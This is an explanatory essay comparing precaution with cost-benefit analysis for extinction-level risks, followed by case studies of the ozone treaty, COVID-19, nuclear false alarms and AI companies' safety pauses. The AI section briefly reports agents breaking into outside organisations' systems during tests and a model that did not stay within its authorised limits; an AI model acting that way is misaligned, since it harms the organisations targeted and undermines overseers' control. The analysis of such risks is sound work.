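Someone who weighs costs and benefits can agree that human extinction would be the worst event in history without treating it as infinitely bad. On this view, the planner should multiply the loss by its probability, as she would any other loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the new fertiliser would save 100,000 people a year from starvation for ten years, and that the worst an escape could do is kill all eight billion people now alive. Granting the licence would then save a million lives, and a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction would cause a million deaths on average. The planner should therefore grant the licence if she puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, but not if she puts it at 1 in 1,000.

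If she also counted people who might live later, she would need the risk to be much lower before approving. Weighing costs and benefits lets her count them, provided she says how much they count. It also requires her to count the people who would starve if she refused, whom a rule against ruin leaves out.

### Rules that forbid every option

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, made the best-known objection to strong precaution. He considered rules as strong as the Wingspread statement, but assumed that only scientifically plausible risks would trigger them. He argued that such a rule gives no guidance because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. For example, requiring long trials for new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good ones from people who need them now, and a country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

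The cost of a precaution can also cause deaths. The American government once considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water that would have cost over 200 million dollars a year. In the worst case, the old limit was killing more than 100 people a year, but the new one might have saved as few as six. Estimates of how much lost income leads to one extra death ran from 7 million to 50 million dollars, so at the low end the rule could have killed about 30 people a year. The Environmental Protection Agency also feared that higher water bills would drive households to private wells, which contained more arsenic. Sunstein acknowledged that researchers dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths, but he only had to show that such deaths were possible, because a possible harm is enough to trigger the strong principle.

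He thought people find the principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. They feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain, trust nature too much, and fear whatever comes easily to mind. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some people took precautions that involved extra driving and probably put themselves in more danger.

The objection is much weaker against a rule that covers only ruin. Refusing the fertiliser licence may leave people hungry, but hunger in some countries would not end the species, so Taleb and colleagues can forbid the factory and permit the refusal without contradiction. Sunstein considered a similar reply, that the dangers of global warming are far greater than those of cutting emissions. He answered that anyone who says this is already weighing risks against each other. That is true, but the weighing may be easy when only one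 option threatens everybody. He also granted that the principle can do some good in practice by making officials attend to distant dangers they would otherwise neglect.

### Catastrophes that are merely possible

Paralysis returns if refusing the licence might also lead to ruin. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that a critic can always make this case if the principle requires only that a catastrophe be possible. Suppose the planner refuses. Harvests then fail in a poor country with nuclear weapons, its government falls, and a general seizes the missiles and starts a war that nobody survives. The story is improbable but possible, so the principle forbids refusal as well.

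Manson compared this with a familiar objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Critics replied that there might instead be a god who punishes exactly those believers, and that one bare possibility cancels the other.

Defenders of precaution can answer with Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic. Biologists can describe each step by which the microbe might spread and test some of those steps in a laboratory, while the general and his missiles are guesswork. In a later paper, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) pointed out a puzzle in this answer, since anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must already know something about its probability. Defenders can accept this, because to answer Manson they need to know only that one danger is far more credible than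 the other, not the odds of either.

Even with a threshold, the total risk still has to be limited, because many dangers that each fall just below it can add up. A threshold also won't always exclude the danger on the other side. Where food shortages have already brought down governments, for example, the link from hunger to war may be credible enough to count.

### If ruin costs infinitely much

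Taleb and colleagues treat total ruin as an infinite harm. Even a billionth of an infinite harm is infinite, so if the factory has any chance of causing ruin, its expected harm is infinite. But if the planner bans the factory and sets up a laboratory to develop a defence against the microbe, the laboratory might leak, so the expected harm of her precaution is infinite too. She cannot tell which is worse by comparing expected harms, even if the factory is 100,000 times more likely to cause the disaster.

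The natural reply is to stop multiplying and compare the probabilities of ruin directly. The planner picks the option with the lowest chance of ruin and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break a tie. This rule is consistent and gives the sensible answer about the factory and the laboratory.

It also has a consequence that few people would accept. Two options rarely carry exactly the same risk of extinction, so ordinary benefits would rarely count. If refusing the licence lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, the planner would have to refuse even if that caused a billion people to starve. Among the eight billion people alive today, that reduction would save less than a hundredth of one life on average. A defender can avoid this result by ignoring tiny differences in risk, or by naming some number of deaths that would outweigh a given reduction in risk. The second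 response treats extinction as finitely bad, and the dispute is then about how bad it is.

### When maximin misleads

Maximin does not require an infinite loss or any probabilities. Many economists say that people always act as if they had probabilities in mind, so true Knightian uncertainty does not exist. In his 2024 paper defending maximin, Sunstein replies that a person can guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn without knowing the urn's contents, but her guess reveals nothing about what is in the urn. Economists have also objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. He thinks this objection assumes that the chooser knows the odds.

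He warns, however, that serious problems arise if eliminating the worst case has any of three effects:

- **It imposes high risks and costs.** Removing the worst case for every possible pandemic might require people to stay at home today, tomorrow and the day after.
- **It gives up large benefits, or even "miracles".** A society that removed every worst case associated with artificial intelligence would also lose great gains in health, safety and wealth.
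- **It creates uncertain risks of its own.** Farmers denied the fertiliser might turn to another engineered microbe that nobody has studied.

He also imagines a society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser disasters, some of them 90% likely. If it paid to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it might have no money left for the disasters that are almost certain. If it applied maximin to all thousand catastrophes, it could end up in poverty.

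Sunstein suggests comparing the sizes of the outcomes even when their probabilities are unknown. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of 2 billion dollars a year at best and a net loss of 10 million at worst. Maximin would require a ban, but a country that could easily absorb the 10 million loss should allow the technology. When officials know the range of possible benefits, they can look for a break-even point. A safety rule that costs 100 million dollars and brings benefits of between 150 million and 5 billion is worth having even at the low end of that range.

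Sunstein concedes that this helps the planner less when losses could range from nothing to extinction. He thinks no simple rule will do in such cases. If the catastrophe is genuine, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more is imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, and he accepts that people may end up taking too many. He and Gardiner therefore agree about the clearest cases. They differ about climate change, where Gardiner judged the cost of cutting emissions manageable and Sunstein expects the cuts to cause significant unemployment and poverty.

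### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Cost-benefit analysis can produce infinities too. The economist Martin Weitzman proved this with what he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He made the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. He also assumed that scientists have too little data to know how widely the possible outcomes of global warming vary, which gives the distribution of losses a fat tail. Under these assumptions, the expected value of setting aside one more dollar for the future has no upper limit.

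A simplified example shows where the infinity comes from. Suppose that each time people's consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to them, and that each further halving is a third as likely as the one before. Each halving then adds 4/3 as much to the expected value as the previous one, so the total grows without limit. If each further halving is only a fifth as likely, each adds 4/5 as much as the last, and the total levels off at 4. In Weitzman's theorem the tail is fatter than in either case, because for large enough losses each further halving is almost as likely as the one before.

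Consumption cannot keep halving forever, because people would die. The analyst therefore has to set a floor on consumption. The table gives the expected value of an extra future dollar, compared with a dollar today, for three floors.

| Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Each halving a third as likely | Each halving a fifth as likely |
|---|---|---|
| About 3% | 11 | 3.0 |
| About 0.1% | 51 | 3.7 |
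| About one millionth | 944 | 4.0 |

The choice of floor hardly matters with the thinner tail, but the result depends almost entirely on it with the fatter one, and the floor is an assumption about outcomes that nobody has ever observed. Weitzman proposed limiting the loss by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on a single life, rather than concluding that societies should spend all they have on the climate. He warned that the answer would depend heavily on that value.

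William Nordhaus, who built one of the most widely used economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and well-being must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would pay any sum to avoid even the smallest chance that an asteroid would leave them with nothing, but real societies do not. Nordhaus also tried extreme assumptions in his own model and found an economic catastrophe only when the climate was very sensitive to greenhouse gases, the damage rose very steeply and governments failed to cut emissions.

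Nordhaus was right that the infinite expected loss comes from the assumptions about preferences and tails, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works once the loss has a limit. But the limit also has to be correct. His point about asteroids shows how people behave, but they may be neglecting such dangers. The last of his three conditions for a catastrophe is a failure of institutions, so his result will reassure a planner only as far as she trusts governments to act.

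### How much precaution the sums can demand

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that weighing costs and benefits supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. Longtermists give great weight to the people who may live in the far future, and one of their arguments implies that the present generation should accept extreme sacrifices to prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government cannot act on that argument and does not need it, because the lives of its present citizens are reason enough for the extra spending.

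The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies cost-benefit analysis to artificial intelligence. He starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on one life. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the average American's share of a year's national income. He compares this with COVID-19, when Americans faced a death rate of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of a year's income in lost economic activity.

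In Jones's model, one representative person divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which the danger either strikes or passes for good. His central case has a 1% chance of extinction if nobody spends anything on safety. Half of that risk cannot be removed, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the rest. If the person gives no weight to future generations, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If she also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5%.

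The right amount to spend can also be zero. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in his central case buys about three dollars' worth of protection. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would buy only 30 cents' worth, so it would be better to spend nothing. He ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

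The value of life in this model is based on a long record of official practice, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction. Jones chose a wide range of values for this effect, and his averages depend on that range. His model therefore supports the claim that a small risk can justify a huge expense more strongly than it supports the 8% figure.

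### Whether the gains have a limit

Jones took the development of AI for granted, whereas Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In their main example, an AI that can do every job better than people takes over the important decisions. The economy then grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75% if the AI's goals match human interests, and everyone dies at once if they do not. The planner in their model discounts the future at 3% a year.

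In this model, the answer depends almost entirely on risk aversion, which also determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the coefficient of risk aversion is 1 or below, well-being can rise without limit as people get richer. Above 1, it approaches a ceiling, so even enormous wealth can add only a limited amount.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Limit to well-being | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
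|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | None | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | None | 45% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.28% |
| 2 | Yes | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, in line with most studies of individual behavior, and conclude that the planner should refuse the gamble unless it is almost completely safe. If well-being has no limit, an infinite gain can outweigh the loss of everyone alive, much as an infinite loss outweighed every benefit in the argument by Taleb and colleagues.

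But Growiec and Prettner's figure of 0.28% also depends on how good they assume life already is. In their model, life has no value at some minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an average American, the minimum would be little more than a dollar a year. With a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth over 400 times what a person consumes in it. Jones's 10 million dollars, spread over 40 remaining years, makes a year worth between four and five times what a person consumes. If we put Jones's value into Growiec and Prettner's formula and change nothing else, the largest acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 20%.

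Their estimates of what people should pay for safety hold up better. With a coefficient of 1, they find that it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With the more usual value of life, the figure is still about three-quarters. These results are consistent with a planner accepting a 45% risk, because both follow from the future being enormously valuable. The planner would gamble to reach such a future if there were no other way, but making it safe is worth nearly any payment, so the planner has reason to spend heavily on safety first.

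### Growth as a source of safety

Precaution could also increase the danger if it slowed economic growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a world already endangered by existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons. If development stopped with the risk at 0.1% a year, that world would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. To have a long future, people would have to reach a state in which the yearly risk keeps falling towards zero, and faster growth would bring them there sooner.

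Trammell and Aschenbrenner then explain why the risk might fall. Poor people have urgent uses for an extra dollar, so they accept dangerous technologies. As they grow richer, further consumption matters less and their lives become more valuable to them, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar one that economists have proposed for pollution. In their illustration, the risk is about 0.1% a year now and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. A sudden ten-year jump ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

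This result holds only if the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1, the same threshold as in Growiec and Prettner's table, and if a society could always lower its risk by spending all further growth on safety. If technology creates dangers faster than safety spending can contain them, growth can't solve the problem.

The model also assumes that someone chooses safety policy well on everyone's behalf. A reader's comment under the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes Carl Shulman's objection that the 2020 version treats policy on extinction as a single decision by the whole world to maximise its welfare. If states wait for one another to pay for safety, the risk may keep rising however rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough.

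*Existential Risk and Growth* also distinguishes the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it. If each new invention carries a fixed risk of disaster when people first try it, faster growth only brings the same risks forward, while stopping would avoid those still to come. The paper's 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

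Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument concerns a general acceleration of technology, so it does not imply that the planner should license the microbe. She could refuse this one factory and still want the economy to grow. They say that encouraging vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well do more for safety than changing the pace of all technological development. Their argument does count against a precautionary rule so broad that it would stop most new technologies.

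### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who wants people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, defends an extreme version of this view. In 2004 he proposed the proactionary principle as a replacement for the precautionary one. He considers the freedom to innovate highly valuable, and perhaps critical, to humanity. Under his principle, officials should count the opportunities lost through a restriction as fully as the direct harm from a technology, and deal with proven dangers before hypothetical ones. Anyone who wants a restriction must justify it.

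Much of this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the burden of proof and the priority for proven dangers go further. They favour innovation before anyone has weighed the evidence, much as the Wingspread statement favours precaution. Under More's principle, the biologists would have to make their case against the fertiliser microbe before the planner could refuse the licence, and the only conclusive evidence might be an escape. Cost-benefit analysis does not require her to wait for such evidence. If her best estimate of the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is eight million lives, even though the danger is still hypothetical.

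## How institutions have done on global dangers

Any estimate of the danger from the fertiliser microbe includes a guess about how well people will contain it. The planner can check that guess against how institutions have handled other global dangers. Governments have spent nearly forty years repairing the ozone layer, but had only weeks to slow the spread of COVID-19. American and Soviet officers had minutes to decide whether a warning of nuclear attack was real. AI companies have recently had to decide whether to stop work they thought was dangerous. Institutions did some of these tasks well and others badly, and the number of people and steps involved does not explain the difference.

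### Repairing the ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Manufacturers once filled refrigerators, spray cans and foams with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs drift up into the layer and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. To let the layer recover, every country had to stop making CFCs and about a hundred related chemicals. Recovery would still be slow, because the gases already in the air last for decades.

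The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger to the ozone layer in 1974. The World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency, issued its first global statement on the danger a year later (WMO, 2025). In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirteen years after the first warning and 28 months after the report of the ozone hole.

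The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak. It required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and scientists soon calculated that chlorine would keep building up. But members could tighten the limits as the science improved. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which made it expensive to stay out.

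Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. According to the 2022 official assessment, summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (November 2026) gives a slightly later date for the Antarctic hole, the 2070s. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

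The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of how well the Montreal Protocol is working. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, which NOAA (2026) attributed to an unusually powerful ring of polar winds. It would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

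Most of the remaining trouble comes from chemicals that the treaty exempts or that companies do not report. Negotiators exempted substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because they expected this use to decline and only 0.5% to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites a study from that April which found that this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% now leaks. At that rate, ozone over the middle latitudes would recover about seven years later. Bourguet and Lickley's *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* (2024) attributes 90% of one CFC's emissions, and 65% of another's, to the production of a single refrigerant.

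The protocol also omits dichloromethane, an industrial solvent. China's emissions of it nearly tripled between 2011 and 2019. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* estimates that if global emissions stayed at their 2019 level, they could delay the Antarctic recovery by around five years.

Some companies broke the treaty's rules. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had risen, although every country had reported an end to production. Dhomse, Feng and colleagues (2019) warned in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* that such emissions set back the hole's recovery. The treaty worked in this case because instruments downwind of the factories, in South Korea and Japan, allowed researchers to trace much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

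Such vigilance is hard to fund once a problem seems solved. WMO has warned that the number of ozone monitoring stations has fallen from 130 to 110, according to the Slovak outlet Refresher's *Ozónová vrstva sa hojí. Európu napriek tomu sužujú vysoké dávky ÚV žiarenia*. When the treaty's members met in Kigali in November 2026, they could not agree on new stations to measure the controlled gases or on stronger action against illegal trade. They gave the treaty's fund $695 million for 2027–2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated the need at $1.23 to $1.69 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat calls the new sum adequate, and nearly half of it is money left over from earlier years.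 Still, Leigh's account of why societies underpay for protection would lead us to expect such a decline.

Governments also had several advantages in protecting the ozone layer. A small number of companies made nearly all the CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter, so officials had few firms to watch. Those firms could sell substitutes, so a ban did not have to ruin them. American officials calculated in the 1980s that their country would gain even if it cut its CFCs alone, so it lacked the usual reason to wait for others. The ozone layer also repairs itself once the chlorine declines, so governments could still correct the weak first treaty, although it led to extra years of thin ozone.

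Governments also had to correct the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut HFC use by 80% by 2047. This history looks much like Wildavsky's trial and error, though it was mostly diplomats and officials who learned from the errors.

### COVID-19

Institutions had much less time to reconsider their decisions when a new virus appeared. Somebody had to notice the first cases and tell other countries, and then governments had to slow the spread while researchers looked for a vaccine.

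In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first *Global Health Security Index*, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. The World Health Organization later estimated that in 2020 and 2021 the United States had about 930,000 excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years, and the United Kingdom about 150,000. That is 0.28% and 0.22% of their populations, compared with 0.19% for the whole world. New Zealand, which the index had ranked 35th, had fewer deaths than in normal years.

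The comparison is unfair to the index in one way, because COVID-19 killed old people far more often than young ones, and both top-ranked countries have older populations than the world as a whole. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure* (Ledesma et al., 2023) adjusted for age and found that countries with higher scores tended to lose fewer people, though the United States remained a clear exception.

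The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries and found no meaningful link between the usual preparedness scores and infection rates. Countries whose people trusted one another more had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, and every country had had at least as much of it as Denmark, the world would have had about 40% fewer infections. Assuming that trust was the cause is a big step, since trusting countries differ from others in many ways. Still, the result suggests that planners should be careful with their agencies' preparedness scores, because it is easier to count laboratories and written plans than to predict whether people will follow the plans.

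The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up at the request of WHO's member states, concluded in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) that the pandemic was preventable. Doctors in Wuhan had noticed an unusual pneumonia in December 2019. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and the panel thought it could have done so by 22 January. Most governments then did little until their own hospitals began to fill, so the panel called February a lost month. Eleven panels and commissions had recommended better preparations since the 2009 influenza pandemic, but governments had not done most of the work.

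Covid-19 vaccines came far sooner than most experts had expected. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Researchers had spent decades on the underlying technique and had studied related viruses, and the American government paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Wildavsky had hoped that the biotechnology industry would be ready for diseases nobody had foreseen, and this response came very close to what he described.

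*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) uses a model to estimate that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in their first year. It estimates that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had vaccinated 40% of its population by the end of 2021, WHO's target. Many poor countries missed that target because rich ones had bought most of the early doses.

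WHO estimated that there were 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported. Institutions failed to contain the virus, but they later saved about as many people as had died. Government contributed to the success as well as the failure, because regulators, public laboratories and state buyers all helped alongside science and business.

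Governments began negotiating a treaty on future pandemics in December 2021, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers are to give WHO rapid access to a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests, at least half of that as a donation. But the negotiators postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries will share dangerous pathogens and the products made from them. No country could sign until the Assembly approved this annex, and the agreement then needed 60 ratifications to take effect. It therefore bound no country when it was adopted, more than five years after the COVID-19 outbreak began. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part in the final talks.

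Governments did finish a smaller reform. They amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, and created a new level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". These changes took effect in September 2025 and may help WHO raise the alarm earlier, but governments can still be slow to act on it, as they were in February 2020.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

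The officers who watch for nuclear missiles must report a real attack within minutes and never mistake anything else for one. Warning systems have given false alarms several times, and the details of four cases are public.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data simulating an attack had got into the live computer system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found they had detected nothing, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

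On 3 June 1980, the number of incoming missiles shown on American warning screens jumped from 2 to 220. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers judged the warning false because the screens at different headquarters disagreed and the sensors showed no attack. The system constantly sent out test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty 46-cent chip had begun replacing the zeros with twos. Three days later, while engineers were still looking for the fault, it happened again.

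On 26 September 1983, a few weeks after Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

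In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but nobody passed the message on to the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the case he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. After a few minutes, the crews saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

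### Is a near miss a failure or a success?

Both sides can cite these alarms as evidence, as they can the accidents that Sagan uncovered. Equipment or communication failed in all four cases, and somebody or something else kept the failure from spreading.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 would probably have ended the same way with a different person on duty, so they count partly as successes for the system. Its designers had provided satellite and radar evidence that did not pass through the faulty part, and checking that evidence was standard procedure. This was the right sort of backup because the cause of the false alarm could not disable it.

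The answer is less clear for 1983. Petrov later said that he had been only about half sure, and that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack. His superiors would still have had to believe the report, and the country's leaders would have had to order a launch, so he was not the only safeguard between the satellite warning and a war. But the safeguard at his own post was his judgement, and the Soviet Union had done little to ensure that another officer would judge the same way.

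Four harmless outcomes are too few to show how often such alarms would lead to disaster. By the same reasoning as for the agency's ten closures, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious false alarm happens once in ten years and that one in twenty leads to a launch. The risk of a launch is then 1 in 200 a year, or 33% over eighty years. There would be a two in three chance of no launch in that time, and people might then conclude that the system was safe.

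The Americans did learn from their false alarms. After 1979, they moved the testing of their warning software to a separate site, and after 1980 they improved the error checks on messages. But the Soviet Union built its own system and had to make its own mistakes. Rival states hide their near misses from one another, so they lose one of the main advantages of trial and error, which is learning from others' mistakes.

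### AI companies and their promises

People have not agreed on how to judge whether institutions are handling the dangers of AI well. Scientists can measure ozone from a balloon, but they have no comparable way to measure how close the world is to losing control of an AI system. They can still check whether companies and governments have done what they said they would do.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in 2023 to stop training more capable systems if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Yudkowsky's account of traps describes the problem well, because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a rival that keeps training.

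In 2026, AI agents from more than one company broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. In August, OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it, too, had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

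These pauses are evidence against the view that a company will never give up money for safety. They also came within weeks, whereas ozone negotiators took years. But the companies stopped only after something had gone wrong, and each decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Because the errors were small enough to survive, the pauses don't answer the AI Futures Project's objection to Narayanan and Kapoor that the biggest error may allow no second attempt.

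Governments have added rules that differ greatly in force. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also has nothing like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which gave countries a reason to join and stay in.

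State laws go further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Union has had binding duties for the most capable general-purpose AI models since August 2025. But in July 2026 it postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date is sixteen months later than originally planned.

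The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that governments acquire enough expertise to judge claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. It also advises them to ask whether evidence that might change their minds will arrive before the harm becomes irreversible. Evidence about the ozone hole arrived in time. Governments also had evidence about the coronavirus in February 2020, but did not act on it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for the work, but the advice is sensible whether or not one shares the institute's fears.

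### How good people are at coordinating

People who write about extinction risks have argued over whether humanity is bad at coordination. The optimists consider it astonishingly good, far better than any other species. They point out that most of them have never had to gather food to survive, and that every day they use dozens of things they could not make alone. Leonard Read's essay *I, Pencil* (1958) made the same point about a pencil, which no single person knows how to produce.

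The pessimists answer that people should be judged by whether they coordinate well enough for the task, not by whether they do better than other animals. Coordinating well enough includes wearing masks during an epidemic and not inventing data in studies that determine which drugs patients receive. This is a good reply, and it means the two sides are often measuring different things. The pencil example shows that people can cooperate on a huge scale when those involved at every step earn something.

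The optimists and pessimists also disagree about why people neglect extinction risks. The optimists blame the poor sense of scale that Day described, and think people would cooperate well enough if they judged the risks correctly. The pessimists think better judgement would not be enough, because a few people may gain from a dangerous activity while everybody shares the risk. The optimists object that extinction would kill those few people too.

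Self-interest may not stop people from endangering everyone, including themselves, even when they judge the danger correctly. Suppose an investor is sure to make a fortune from a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. If he cares only about himself, he weighs the fortune against a 1 in 1,000 chance of his own death, and people accept risks of that size for much less. The expected loss for the rest of the world is eight million lives.

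The cases support different explanations. Governments had strong selfish reasons to act in February 2020, since their own voters were at risk of dying, so their delay looks more like bad judgement than a conflict of interest. Anthropic's leaders had warned for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and the company still withdrew its promise to pause, so competition explains that decision better than ignorance does. With the ozone layer, the science was clear enough and acting happened to serve the selfish interests involved. The ozone treaty therefore fits both the optimistic view that humanity cooperates when it has to and the pessimistic view that it cooperates only when doing so requires little sacrifice.

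### Which tasks institutions tend to fail

Institutions did not fail mainly because tasks were complex, since in these cases the simple tasks did not go best. Declaring an emergency a week earlier would have taken one decision by one committee. Developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine took tens of thousands of volunteers, new factories and supply chains across several continents, yet it succeeded in record time. The ozone treaty also succeeded, though it involved every country in the world and about a hundred chemicals.

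| Task | Time available | Did partial or late success still help? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the use of CFCs | Decades | Yes | 99.5% phased out |
| Containing the new virus | Weeks | A little | It spread worldwide |
| Producing a vaccine | Months | Yes, and a single success was enough | Under eleven months |
| Rejecting false nuclear warnings | Minutes | No | No launches in four known alarms |
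| Pausing dangerous AI work | Unknown | Unknown | Some pauses, one promise withdrawn |

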